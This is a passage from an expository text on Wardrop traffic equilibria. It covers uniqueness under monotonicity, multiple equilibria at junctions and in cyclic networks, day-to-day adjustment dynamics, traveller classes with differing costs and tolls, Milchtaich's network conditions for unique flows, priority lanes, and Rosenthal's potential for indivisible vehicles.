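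Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find it. Applying P repeatedly works in the first case, since each step cuts the distance between x and 2/3 to a quarter of what it was. In the second case, starting from 0.51 gives 0.52, 0.54, 0.58 and so on until everyone is on road 1, so the procedure never reaches the equal split.

The theorem also requires continuity. The earlier example, with a road whose time jumps from one hour to three, has no Wardrop equilibrium, and the function P also jumps in that example.

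### Uniqueness by monotonicity

For separate links, strictly rising travel times make link flows unique. The corresponding property for links that affect each other is that, for any two different flows f and g,

(t(f) − t(g))·(f − g) > 0.

Consider the change in each link's time multiplied by the change in its flow, summed over all links. Travel times are strictly monotone if this sum is positive for any two different patterns of link flows. If the sum is never negative but can be zero, they are monotone but not strictly so. Travel times are strictly monotone when each link's time depends only on its own flow and strictly rises with it, because every link whose flow changes adds a positive product and the other links add zero.

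Suppose strictly monotone times had two equilibria with different link flows, f and g. Each would satisfy the variational inequality with the other as the alternative:

t(f)·(g − f) ≥ 0 and t(g)·(f − g) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives (t(f) − t(g))·(f − g) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Equilibrium link flows are therefore unique.

Moving a flow δ from road 2 to road 1 changes t₁ by (1 − a)δ and t₂ by −(1 − b)δ. Multiplying each road's change in flow by its change in travel time and adding the results gives (2 − a − b)δ², so travel times are strictly monotone if a + b is below 2. As x goes from 0 to 1, the difference t₁ − t₂ changes linearly from a − 1 to 1 − b. If a and b are both below 1, the difference rises from negative to positive, and the only equilibrium is where it equals zero. If a and b both exceed 1, the difference falls from positive to negative. An empty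 road is then slower than a road carrying everyone, so both extremes are equilibria, as is the split where the times are equal.

| a | b | Symmetric | Strictly monotone | Flow on road 1 at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | no | yes | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | no | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| 2 | 3 | no | no | 0, 1/3 or 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | no | no | 1 |

Roads can have either symmetry or monotonicity without the other. Symmetry guarantees a potential, while monotonicity limits how many equilibria there are. The last row also shows that strict monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium.

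With a = b = 2, each road's time rises with the flow on either road, yet there are three equilibria. Boyles and colleagues warn that students often assume that rising times are enough for monotonicity. Monotonicity depends on whether a road's time responds more to its own traffic than to the other road's. Here a driver who switches roads reduces the travel time on the road they join, because they delay it less by driving on it than by driving on the other road. The trip takes an hour in the two equilibria where everyone takes the same road, and an hour and a half in the one where drivers split equally.

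If a + b is exactly 2, travel times are monotone but not strictly monotone, and even the trip time can vary between equilibria. Suppose road 1 takes 1 + x₁ + 2x₂ hours and road 2 takes 2 + x₂. With a demand of 1, both roads take 2 + x₂ hours at every split, so every split is an equilibrium. The trip takes two hours if everyone is on road 1 and three if everyone is on road 2. If each link's travel time depended only on its own flow and was nondecreasing, the trip time would be the same in every equilibrium.

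The sum a + b also determines whether a common method of computing equilibria works. According to Boyce and colleagues, modellers usually solve a variational inequality as a series of optimisation problems. One way is to fix the effects between links at their current values, so that each link's time depends only on its own flow, then solve Beckmann's program, update the effects and repeat. On the two roads, each round multiplies the distance from an equilibrium in which both roads are used by (a + b)/2, so the distance grows if a + b is above 2. With a = 0 and b = 1/2, if road 1 starts empty, its flow after each of the first four rounds is 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664, approaching 2/3.

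### A junction with three equilibria

Boyles and colleagues show that several equilibria also arise with a standard model of a give-way junction. Each hour 1,800 vehicles choose between two roads. Road 1 always takes 300 seconds. Road 2 takes 120 seconds when empty, but its drivers must give way to road 1's traffic. The first driver in the queue needs a gap of at least four seconds, and each further driver who uses the same gap needs another two seconds.

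| Flow on road 1 | Flow on road 2 | Time on road 1 (seconds) | Time on road 2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 300 | 182 |
| 362 | 1,438 | 300 | 300 |
| 892 | 908 | 300 | 300 |

When road 1 is empty, 1,800 vehicles an hour can leave road 2, but only about 850 can when road 1 carries 892 an hour. Over part of this range, drivers who move from road 2 to road 1 make road 2 slower for those who stay, because each one removes more than one gap that the queue on road 2 could have used.

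If the flow on road 1 is slightly below 362, road 2 is quicker, and drivers leave road 1 until it is empty. If the flow is slightly above 362, road 2 is slower, and drivers move to road 1 until it carries 892. The middle equilibrium is therefore unstable. Small disturbances to the other two die out.

A planner evaluating an improvement has to know which equilibrium applies. Cutting the travel time on road 1 by ten seconds saves every driver ten seconds if both roads are in use at the stable equilibrium, but saves no time if road 1 is empty.

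### Three roads in a cycle

On two roads with fixed demand a potential always exists, so showing what happens without one takes at least three. Suppose three parallel roads share a demand of 1, and each gives way to the next:

t₁ = x₁ + c·x₂, t₂ = x₂ + c·x₃, t₃ = x₃ + c·x₁,

where c is positive. If a potential existed, moving drivers from one road to another would change it by the difference between the two times, added up over the drivers who move. Start with everyone on road 1 and move them one by one to road 2. When a flow s has moved, t₂ = s and t₁ = 1 − s + cs, and adding up t₂ − t₁ as s goes from 0 to 1 gives −c/2. Moving everyone on from road 2 to road 3, and then from road 3 back to road 1, changes the potential by −c/2 each time. After the round trip the flows are the same as at the start, but the potential would be 3c/2 lower. No function can do this, so there is no potential for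 any positive c.

There is nevertheless exactly one equilibrium, with a third of the drivers on each road. No road can be empty at equilibrium. Suppose one is. Then some road in use gives way to an empty one, and we can number the roads so that these are road 2 and road 3. Their times are t₂ = x₂ and t₃ = c·x₁, so equilibrium requires x₂ ≤ c·x₁. Road 1 is therefore also in use and cannot be slower than road 2, so x₁ + c·x₂ ≤ x₂. Together these give x₂ ≤ c(1 − c)x₂, which is impossible because x₂ > 0 and c(1 − c) is never more than 1/4.

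All three roads are therefore in use and take equally long. Suppose road 1 carries at least as much traffic as either of the others. Setting t₁ = t₂ gives x₁ − x₂ = c(x₃ − x₂), so x₃ ≥ x₂. Setting t₂ = t₃ gives x₂ − x₃ = c(x₁ − x₃), so x₂ ≥ x₃. Hence x₂ = x₃, and the first equation gives x₁ = x₂.

Monotonicity holds for only some values of c. If the flows change by d₁, d₂ and d₃, which add up to zero, the sum of products is

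(1 − c/2)(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²).

This is positive for c below 2 and negative for c above 2, where the equilibrium is still unique but the proof by monotonicity no longer applies.

### Adjustment from day to day

Forecasting with an equilibrium assumes that traffic will reach it. If a potential exists, this follows from the mild assumption that drivers on balance drift towards quicker routes. As on Pigou's roads, a small group that moves to a quicker route lowers Φ by the total time its drivers save, so Φ keeps falling as drivers drift. Traffic can never return to an earlier pattern, because Φ would have to rise.

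Sandholm (2000, published in 2001), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, generalised this observation to games among a continuum of players whose payoffs are the slopes of a single function, the potential. The routing model is one of his examples. Its payoffs are travel times with a minus sign, so his potential rises where Φ falls. He made two main assumptions about how players adjust. Whenever the flows are changing, strategies with higher payoffs must on balance be growing, and the flows may stand still only at an equilibrium. Play then approaches equilibria from any starting point.

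Drivers can reach an equilibrium even when travel times are not monotone. With a = b = 2 they still do, but which one depends on where they start. Sandholm also proved that an isolated equilibrium is stable, meaning that traffic returns to it after a small disturbance, exactly when it is a local minimum of Φ. On these two roads Φ is 1/2 + x(1 − x), up to an additive constant, so the equilibria with all traffic on one road are stable and the equal split, where Φ is highest, is not.

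When there is no potential Φ, monotonicity can be used in its place. Smith (1984), in *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*, modelled drivers who switch to faster routes over time. He proved that if travel times are monotone and no link has a fixed capacity, the flows converge to the set of Wardrop equilibria.

A simpler rule shows why. On parallel roads, let each road's flow grow at a rate equal to the average time of the roads minus its own time, so that quick roads gain traffic and slow ones lose it. Let x* be the equilibrium. While all roads are in use, the squared distance from x to x* changes at the rate −2t(x)·(x − x*). By the variational inequality, t(x*)·(x − x*) is zero or positive, so this rate is at most

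−2(t(x) − t(x*))·(x − x*),

which is negative if travel times are strictly monotone. The flows therefore keep getting closer to the equilibrium.

On the three roads in a cycle, the squared distance D from equal thirds changes at the rate (c − 2)D. For c = 1 the flows spiral inwards. For c = 3 they spiral outwards, and D doubles every 0.69 units of time. Then, if road 1 has slightly too much traffic, drawn equally from the other two roads, road 3 becomes the slowest because it gives way to road 1. Its drivers leave, mostly for road 2. The growing traffic on road 2 slows road 1, whose drivers leave for road 3, and so on around the cycle, with each swing larger than the last. The flows cannot settle elsewhere because there is no other equilibrium, so for c above 2 they never reach the single outcome that satisfies Wardrop's condition.

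Even when travel times are strictly monotone, a drift towards quicker routes does not guarantee convergence to equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable games and their dynamics*, proved that the equilibria of such games attract play under a wide range of adjustment rules, though not as wide as for games with a potential. Convergence can depend in particular on whether the rates at which players take up each strategy are the partial derivatives of some function.

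The cycle with c = 1, where travel times are strictly monotone, is an example. If each road follows the simple rule but also gains half the difference between the time on the road before it in the cycle and the time on the road after it, these extra gains, multiplied by the roads' times, sum to zero. The drift is therefore still on balance towards quicker roads, but D now grows at the rate D/2 and the flows move away from equal thirds. This could not happen if the travel times had a potential Φ, because any such drift would lower Φ.

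Instability of this kind also arises in models of rush-hour traffic. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) studies travellers who face a queue and choose when to travel. The model has a unique equilibrium, but that equilibrium is unstable under a wide family of day-to-day adjustment rules in which travellers respond selfishly to how their costs change around their current arrival time. Even if the queue starts arbitrarily close to its equilibrium pattern, it does not converge to that pattern.

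## Travellers who differ in their costs

In the earlier cases, all travellers on a road take the same time and care only about time. In practice, a well-paid commuter may pay a toll that a student would drive miles to avoid, hills slow a loaded lorry more than a car, and some drivers do not know that a back road exists.

To let costs differ while keeping travellers infinitesimal, we sort travellers into classes and give each class k its own cost function tₐₖ(x) on each link a, where x is the link's total flow from all classes. Wardrop's condition then applies to each class separately, so if class k uses a route, no other route for the same trip costs class k less.

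### Tolls and values of time

On Pigou's roads, A takes x hours and B always takes one. A now charges a toll of 0.4, while B is free. Half the travellers value an hour at 1 and the other half at 2. If the unit of money is £10, the toll is £4 and the two classes value an hour at £10 and £20.

For someone who values an hour at v, a trip on A costs v·x + 0.4 in money. Dividing both roads' costs by v converts them to hours without changing which road is cheaper, and a trip on A is then equivalent to x + 0.4/v hours. The toll is therefore equivalent to 0.4 hours for low-value travellers and 0.2 hours for high-value travellers. Low-value travellers prefer A while its flow is below 0.6, and high-value travellers prefer it while its flow is below 0.8.

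The equilibrium flow on A is 0.6. All the high-value travellers take A, making up 0.5 of this flow, and the trip costs them the equivalent of 0.8 hours. The other 0.1 are low-value travellers, for whom both roads cost one hour. If the flow on A were below 0.6, everyone would prefer A. If it were above 0.6, all the low-value travellers would leave and the flow would fall to 0.5 or less.

After the division by v, the two classes' costs differ only by a constant. Suppose the same is true on every link of a network, so that class k's cost on link a is tₐ(x) + cₐₖ. Let fₐₖ be class k's flow on the link. Then

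Σₐ Φₐ(fₐ) + Σₐ Σₖ cₐₖ · fₐₖ

is a potential. The second sum adds the route's constants to the slope, which is now class k's cost. It is linear and leaves the function convex, so the existence and uniqueness results for Beckmann's program carry over. In the toll example, the slope is x − 0.6 for low-value travellers and x − 0.8 for high-value ones, which gives the same equilibrium as before.

This case also covers drivers who do not know about a road. They behave as if it had a very large constant cost, so ignorance alone cannot make link flows non-unique. Tolls that differ by class are constants too. *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (2024) allows such tolls in a model of the San Francisco Bay Area, where the classes differ in how much they value time. In *Credit-Based Congestion Pricing* (2022), some travellers pay their tolls from a limited budget over several periods. Link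 flows are still unique in that model, and a convex program finds the equilibrium if those travellers' values of time do not change between periods.

On Pigou's roads, the best toll leaves identical drivers no better off until the revenue is returned to them. With the two classes, a toll of 0.5 puts exactly the high-value travellers on A. Their time and toll together are equivalent to 0.75 hours, compared with a full hour without the toll, while the low-value travellers still need an hour on B. The toll therefore minimises total time and benefits one class without harming the other, even before the revenue is spent. Any toll between 0.5 and 1 divides the traffic in the same way, but the gain to the high-value travellers falls to zero as the toll approaches 1.

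The number of classes can be infinite. If values of time are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the toll is 0.4, everyone who values an hour at more than about 1.31 takes A, so the flow on A is 0.69. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, proves that link flows are unique whenever costs differ by constants. The proof adds up inequalities over individual travellers, so it does not depend on the number of classes. For computation, according to *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (2026), the usual formulations handle finitely many classes with an extra index, but infinitely many classes need other methods.

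If a toll rises with traffic, dividing it by travellers' different values of time produces functions with different slopes, and a potential may no longer exist.

### When the potential disappears

Slopes matter because of the symmetry condition from the previous section. Suppose each link has one copy for each class, and traffic on any copy slows traffic on all the others. The condition then requires an extra vehicle of class I to delay class II exactly as much as an extra vehicle of class II delays class I. Because costs depend only on the total flow, these delays are the slopes of the two classes' cost functions, which are equal at every flow only if the functions differ by a constant.

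Rescaling a class's costs, as with values of time, sometimes restores the condition, but not in general. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* (2013) studies when a potential exists for different types of vehicle. It shows that if one exists, finding an equilibrium becomes an optimisation problem, which is tractable if the potential is convex.

Without a potential, existence needs a fixed-point theorem. For finitely many classes, the argument with Brouwer's theorem carries over, because the flows on the copies still form a convex, closed and bounded set. But every traveller might be different. For that case we follow the travellers' choices directly, and ask what flow on road A would result if everyone expected a given flow there and then took their cheapest road. In the toll example with two classes, the answers are:

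| Expected flow on A | Resulting flow on A |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | anything from 0.5 to 1 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 |

An equilibrium is an expected flow that can also be the resulting flow, and 0.6 is the only one. Some expected flows have many possible results, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Kakutani's theorem extends it to this case. It requires the set of results to be non-empty and convex for every expected flow. It also requires a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of expected flows and a matching sequence of results both converge, the limit of the results is a possible result for the limit of the expected flows.

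The graph is closed because costs are continuous, and the set of resulting flows is convex because travellers form a continuum. At an expected flow of 0.6, the low-value travellers are indifferent and can divide in any proportion, so the resulting flow can be anything from 0.5 to 1. If they had to move as a single block, the resulting flow could only be 0.5 or 1, and no expected flow would match the flow it produced.

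When every traveller is different, there may be no class whose members can divide in this way. But if two patterns of choices both give every traveller a least-cost route, we can assign half the travellers to each pattern so that the flow on every route is midway between its flows under the two patterns. A theorem of measure theory guarantees that such an assignment exists when no traveller has positive size.

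Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players, using mathematics developed for markets with a continuum of traders. Under a restriction on payoffs, it proved that an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. Rath's *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (1992) gave a simpler proof for payoffs that depend on a player's own action and the average response of the others. Routing has this form, since a traveller's cost depends on their own route and the share of travellers on each route. Milchtaich's version for networks requires each traveller's costs to be continuous in the flow and to vary across travellers regularly enough for us to add up their choices, but costs need not rise with traffic.

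### A network with a continuum of equilibria

Existence is therefore as safe as it was for identical travellers, but uniqueness is not. Milchtaich gives an example with an origin O, a town M in the middle and a destination D. Roads 1 and 2 run from O to M, roads 3 and 4 run from M to D, and road 5 is a bypass from O to D. Total demand is 1, divided among three classes. Each class can use the bypass or one route through M, and its costs on all other roads are prohibitive. If xᵢ is the flow on road i, the costs are:

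| Class | Size | Route through M | Cost through M | Cost on the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3/7 | roads 2 and 3 | (6/7 + 3x₂) + 3x₃ | 6x₅ |
| II | 2/7 | roads 2 and 4 | 8x₂ + x₄ | 6x₅ |
| III | 2/7 | roads 1 and 3 | x₁ + 8x₃ | 6x₅ |

Suppose class I takes the bypass and the other two classes go through M. The bypass carries 3/7 and each of the other roads carries 2/7. The cost to class I is 6 · 3/7 = 18/7, and it would be 6/7 + 6/7 + 6/7 = 18/7 through M. The cost to each of classes II and III is 16/7 + 2/7 = 18/7, and it would be 18/7 on the bypass. No traveller can lower their cost by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

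Now suppose class I goes through M and the others take the bypass. Roads 2 and 3 carry 3/7 each, roads 1 and 4 are empty, and the bypass carries 4/7. Class I has a cost of 6/7 + 9/7 + 9/7 = 24/7, the same as it would have on the bypass. Classes II and III have a cost of 6 · 4/7 = 24/7 on the bypass, and would have the same cost, 8 · 3/7 = 24/7, through M. This is also an equilibrium, and every trip costs a third more than in the previous one.

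The flows between these two equilibria are also equilibria. If a share λ of each class travels as in the higher-cost equilibrium and the rest as in the lower-cost one, the bypass carries (3 + λ)/7, roads 2 and 3 carry (2 + λ)/7 each, and roads 1 and 4 carry 2(1 − λ)/7 each. Each class then has a cost of (18 + 6λ)/7 on both of its routes.

The equilibria differ because a class I traveller who goes through M uses both road 2, which class II needs, and road 3, which class III needs. When class I, with a flow of 3/7, leaves the bypass, it displaces the other two classes, whose combined flow is 4/7. They move to the bypass and crowd it, which makes class I's move worthwhile. Strict monotonicity would rule out a second equilibrium, but the sum that it requires to be positive is zero here.

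That zero is a coincidence, but the existence of several equilibria is not. If we change each 8 in the table to 8.7, each 6 that multiplies x₅ to 6.5, and the constant 6/7 to 1.1, everyone strictly prefers their own route in both equilibria. Trips cost about 2.8 in one equilibrium and 3.7 in the other, and both equilibria persist under small further changes to the cost functions.

The original example also contains a form of Braess's paradox. Milchtaich points out that if the constant 6/7 is any larger, only the lower-cost equilibrium remains, and if it is any smaller but still positive, only the higher-cost one does. Improving road 2 for class I so that the constant falls from 1 to 0.8 therefore raises class I's cost from 2.57 to 3.37 and the other classes' cost from 2.57 to 3.43. With identical travellers, the paradox cannot occur on this network, because its roads are joined only in series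 and in parallel.

### Equilibria that the classes rank differently

In Milchtaich's other main example, roads 1 and 3 run directly from O to D. Roads 2 and 4 run from O to a junction, and road 5 continues from the junction to D. Each class again has two affordable routes, which the table calls its left route and its right route:

| Class | Size | Left route | Right route | Cost if all go left | Cost if all go right |
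|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4/13 | road 1: 3.1 + x₁ | roads 2 and 5: 8x₂ + x₅ | 3.41 | 3.08 |
| II | 5/13 | roads 2 and 5: x₂ + x₅ | road 3: 0.5 + x₃ | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| III | 4/13 | road 3: 8x₃ | roads 4 and 5: 2.1 + x₄ + x₅ | 2.46 | 3.02 |

If all travellers take their left routes, switching would raise a traveller's cost to 3.46 in class I, 0.81 in class II and 2.48 in class III. If they all take their right routes, switching would raise it to 3.10, 0.92 and 3.08 respectively. Both are therefore equilibria. Class I prefers the right-route equilibrium, while classes II and III prefer the left-route one, which also has the lower average cost (2.10 against 2.22).

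The disagreement results from the network's shape. Each of its four routes contains a road that no other route uses. Milchtaich proved in separate work that on such networks no equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another division of traffic, whatever the cost functions are. This result does not apply to the network with the bypass, because every road on the route along roads 2 and 3 also belongs to another route.

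*On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2019) describes a similar case in terms of information. Three groups of drivers each ignore some of the roads, and the game has two equilibria. One group has a cost of 40.4 in both, while the other two have costs of 41 and 43 in one equilibrium and 43 and 41 in the other. Ignoring a road acts like adding a constant to its cost, so it could not have produced this result by itself. The groups also respond to congestion at different rates, with one road having a cost of 20x for one group and 19 + x for another.

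### Which networks guarantee unique flows

Both examples rely on routes that share roads. On parallel roads, link flows are unique however much the classes differ, provided that all costs strictly rise with flow. Suppose there are two equilibria f and g, and let S be the set of roads that carry more traffic in f than in g. Some class must have more of its traffic on S in f than in g. That class uses some road r in S under f, and some road s outside S under g. Its costs then satisfy

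tᵣ(f) ≤ tₛ(f) ≤ tₛ(g) ≤ tᵣ(g) < tᵣ(f).

The class chose r over s in f, road s carries at least as much traffic in g as in f, the class chose s over r in g, and road r carries less traffic in g than in f. Together these facts imply that the class's cost on r in f is less than itself, which is impossible. S is therefore empty, so no road carries more traffic in f than in g. Since the total traffic is the same in both, each road carries the same traffic in f and g.

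This argument depends on strictly rising costs. Suppose that, on each of two roads, a flow of x costs a third of the travellers x, while the rest are insensitive to flow and need an hour on either road. In one equilibrium, both groups divide equally between the roads, and the sensitive travellers each have a cost of 1/2. In another, the insensitive travellers all take one road and the sensitive travellers take the other, at a cost of 1/3 each. With identical travellers, equilibrium costs are unique even when travel times are constant over some range of flows.

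Daganzo proved in 1983 that the equilibrium is unique on any network if commuters differ in their tastes for routes but dislike lost time equally. Konishi (2004), in *Uniqueness of User Equilibrium in Transportation Networks with Heterogeneous Commuters*, proves uniqueness for simple networks and a general class of preferences. He also shows by example that uniqueness can fail on larger networks if the dislike of lost time varies too.

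Milchtaich found exactly how far the guarantee extends for networks with one origin and one destination. Draw two separate routes from O to D, choose any two points on them, and join these points by any number of additional separate roads. He calls the result, or a single route by itself, nearly parallel. Depending on the points, it is one of the following:

- a set of parallel roads
- two routes, one of which divides into parallel roads for part of its length
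- Braess's network, with one or more middle links.

The theorem states that link flows are unique for every choice of strictly rising cost functions if and only if the network is nearly parallel or a chain of nearly parallel networks, each starting where the previous one ends. The condition for the travellers' costs to be unique is the same. Any other network contains at least one of four forbidden networks:

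- two direct roads, together with two roads that merge into a shared final road, as in the example where the classes disagree
- the same network with O and D exchanged, so that a shared first road forks
- two parallel roads followed by two more, with a bypass around all four, as in the example with costs of 18/7 and 24/7
- the network with the bypass, but with a connecting road between the two pairs.

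A network contains a forbidden network if we can build it from the forbidden one by adding roads, inserting points along roads, or putting a short new road between O or D and some of the roads that meet there. With suitable costs, each step preserves the two equilibria of the forbidden network. We can give an added road a cost so high that nobody uses it. We can give a short new road at O or D a cost so low that nobody changes route, because everyone strictly prefers their route in both equilibria.

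The other half of the theorem extends the argument for parallel roads. Take a network with one direct road and a bundle of parallel roads that merge into a shared road. Suppose the shared road carries at least as much traffic in equilibrium g as in f, so the direct road carries no more in g than in f. Call the bundle roads that carry more traffic in g the busier roads. Anyone who uses a busier road in g chose it even though it was slower than in f, the shared road was no quicker, and the direct road and the other bundle roads were no slower. They would therefore also have used a busier road in f. So the busier roads cannot carry more traffic in g than in f, which is a contradiction.

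With a second direct road, the argument fails because the shared road and one of the direct roads can both gain traffic. In the example where the classes disagree, when everyone moves from their left route to their right one, road 5 gains a flow of 3/13, road 3 gains 1/13 and road 1 loses 4/13.

For Braess's network, Milchtaich has to check how the flows on all four outer links could change, and each case ends in a similar contradiction. The network therefore has unique link flows for any mixture of classes, so Braess's paradox can still occur in a network with unique link flows.

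A street grid of any size contains a forbidden network, so the theorem rarely guarantees a planner a unique equilibrium. Some cost functions on such a grid produce several equilibria, but the theorem does not imply that this is common in practice. Ruling out several equilibria on a larger network requires assumptions about the cost functions, such as monotonicity. Boyles and colleagues describe the general problem with several classes as hard to solve without fairly strong assumptions about how the classes interact.

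Milchtaich also treats every road as open in both directions and represents a one-way street by a very high cost in the wrong direction. If the network's definition included the permitted directions, the list would be incomplete, because some one-way networks outside it also have unique flows. Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, obtain comparable results for players who each control a large amount of flow.

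### Which class uses which road

Unique link flows do not determine which travellers use each link. A planner who wants to keep lorries away from a school needs that information. Cianfanelli and Como give an example with two parallel roads and two classes, each with a demand of 1. At flow f, road 1 costs class I f + 1 and class II 2f, while road 2 costs class I 2f and class II f + 1. At equilibrium each road carries a flow of 1, and both roads cost every traveller 2. Any division of the classes between the roads that keeps the two flows equal is therefore an equilibrium.

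This ambiguity disappears if we change the costs slightly. If the constant in class I's cost on road 1 rises from 1 to 1.1, all of class I takes road 2 and all of class II takes road 1. If it falls to 0.9, all of class I takes road 1 and all of class II takes road 2. Each road still carries a flow of 1 in both cases.

Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, proves that this is typical of parallel roads. For almost all cost functions, in a topological sense, the equilibrium is unique, including the classes' choices. If there are finitely many classes, an arbitrarily small change to the exceptional cost functions can make the equilibrium unique, and it then remains unique under any sufficiently small further change. Milchtaich (2005) extends the result to exactly the networks that guarantee unique link flows, which are the nearly parallel networks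 and those formed by connecting them in series. Predictions are still fragile near the exceptions. In the example, a tiny error in estimating class I's costs would lead to predicting the wrong road for all its members.

The same theorem limits how many classes can be indifferent between roads. For almost all cost functions, if we take the number of roads that tie for lowest cost for each class and subtract one, the sum over the classes is at most the number of roads minus one. On two roads, then, at most one class is indifferent, like the low-value travellers in the toll example. Both classes are indifferent in the example from Cianfanelli and Como, which is only possible because its cost functions are exceptional. Milchtaich also applied the rule to animal species that share habitats, where it implies that most species should be specialists if there are many more species than habitats.

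### Several origins and destinations

Real networks serve many trips at once. To handle this, Milchtaich suggests connecting all origins to one imaginary origin and all destinations to one imaginary destination, using very high costs to keep each traveller to their own trip. These costs are constants, which also shows why Beckmann's program can handle several demands without difficulty. If the enlarged network is on Milchtaich's list, link flows in the original network are unique for any classes of traveller. But the enlarged network is usually too complicated to be on the list, even when the flows are unique.

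Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The Uniqueness Property for Networks with Several Origin-Destination Pairs*, study ring roads, where each origin-destination pair has one clockwise and one anticlockwise route. They show that link flows are unique for all strictly increasing costs if and only if at most two of these routes use each direction of each stretch of road.

Suppose that a ring road meets this condition but has two equilibria, and that a net flow δ of travellers on one trip switches from anticlockwise to clockwise between the first and the second. This alone would make their new route slower and their old one quicker. Some stretch of road on these routes must therefore have changed the other way, which requires travellers on the only other trip that uses it to make an opposite switch larger than δ. The same argument applies to those travellers, so there must be a still larger switch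 on another trip, and so on. The switches keep growing, so no trip can appear twice, which is impossible because the number of trips is finite. If three routes share a stretch of road, two smaller switches can together exceed δ and the argument fails. Meunier and Pradeau construct linear costs with two different equilibria for every such ring.

For example, if travellers go from an airport on the ring to three different towns, all three clockwise routes begin with the same stretch of road, so unique flows are not guaranteed. *Uniqueness of equilibrium on rings* (2012), an earlier version of the work, shows that a ring with one or two trips always has unique flows and that a ring with more than four trips never guarantees them. All rings with this guarantee come from nine basic networks, and Milchtaich's theorem covers only the smallest of these.

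### Priority lanes

Travellers with identical preferences can also divide themselves into classes. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, study networks where each link has a free regular lane and a priority lane with a fee. Priority travellers go ahead of everyone in the regular lane. Suppose that on Pigou's road A, where the average time is x, v travellers pay a fee w, measured in hours, and r travellers do not. The average cost is then v + w for those who pay and 2v + r for those who do not.

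The difference between the two costs is v + r − w, so paying is worthwhile exactly when the total flow v + r exceeds the fee w. When it does, everybody pays, so nobody gets ahead of anyone else and the optional fee works as a toll. When the flow is below the fee, nobody pays. When the two are equal, travellers are indifferent and any number may pay.

With a fee of 1/2 and road B as the alternative, the equilibrium flow on A is 1/2, and everyone on A pays. This is the system optimum, which a compulsory toll of 1/2 also produces. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that on any network with linear travel times, if the fee on each link equals x · t′(x) at the optimal flow, every equilibrium has the least possible total time, even though no one has to pay.

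Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any fees by applying Kakutani's theorem to a network in which each link has a regular and a priority copy. The cost of a link jumps when its flow reaches the point at which travellers start to pay. Beckmann's potential is still convex in the total flows, but minimizing it does not determine how many travellers pay on each link. They chose this approach because they were concerned that different routes might require different splits on the same link.

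The first-order conditions for travel times that jump seem to remove this difficulty, because they assign a link at its jump a single cost between the values on either side. At the critical flow, the cost to every traveller on the link rises continuously from the lower value to the higher one as the share of travellers who pay goes from none to all, so some share produces the required cost. If the travellers on each route pay in that proportion on that link, nobody can gain by switching lanes or routes.

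Equilibria can still differ in who pays. If A is the only road, the demand is 1/2 and the fee is 1/2, there is one equilibrium in which everyone pays and another in which nobody does. The trip takes half an hour on average in both, but the total cost per traveller is twice as high when everyone pays. Li and colleagues prove that the average time on each link is the same in all equilibria, and so is the total flow if travel times strictly increase with flow.

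The fees must vary between links to achieve the optimum. In one family of networks, each route has a different number of links, so a single fee is too high for some routes and too low for others. As these networks grow, the price of anarchy under the best uniform fee approaches 4/3, the worst value possible without fees.

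## Whole vehicles that cannot be divided

Travellers so far have been infinitesimal, but a lorry, a convoy or a large block of data has to take a single route and noticeably slows it. Suppose n vehicles of equal size share a network, and tₐ(k) is the time on link a when k vehicles use it. A driver who joins a link already carrying k vehicles takes tₐ(k + 1) to cross it, because the new vehicle counts too. At a Nash equilibrium, drivers allow for this effect when they compare routes.

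In a pure equilibrium every player makes a definite choice, while in a mixed one players may choose at random. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but some finite games, such as matching pennies, have no pure one. The earlier existence proofs relied on a convex set of flows, but whole vehicles can be divided among the routes in only finitely many ways.

### Rosenthal's potential

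Equal vehicles nevertheless always have a pure equilibrium, as Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved. The proof uses a sum where Beckmann's potential has an integral:

R = Σₐ [tₐ(1) + tₐ(2) + … + tₐ(nₐ)],

where nₐ is the number of vehicles on link a.

Suppose a driver switches from route r to route s. Links that belong to both routes keep the same number of vehicles. Each link that the driver leaves loses the last term of its sum, tₐ(nₐ), which is the time the driver used to need there. Each link that the driver joins gains the term tₐ(nₐ + 1), which is the time the driver now needs there. Therefore

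R(after) − R(before) = the driver's new time − the driver's old time.

For infinitesimal travellers the same statement about Φ holds only for small groups and up to a small error. Here it is exact.

There are finitely many ways to assign the vehicles to routes, so R has a minimum. At a minimum, no switch can lower R, so no driver can gain by switching and the assignment is a pure equilibrium. Any sequence of improving switches also ends, because each switch lowers R and so no assignment can recur.

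Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, notes that the proof requires no assumptions about the travel times, which may fall as traffic grows. They may also jump. In an earlier example, road 1 takes one hour when it carries less than half the traffic and three hours otherwise, while road 2 always takes two hours. Infinitesimal travellers have no equilibrium there, but ten whole vehicles have one, with four on road 1 and six on road 2. A fifth vehicle on road 1 would need three hours, so nobody switches.

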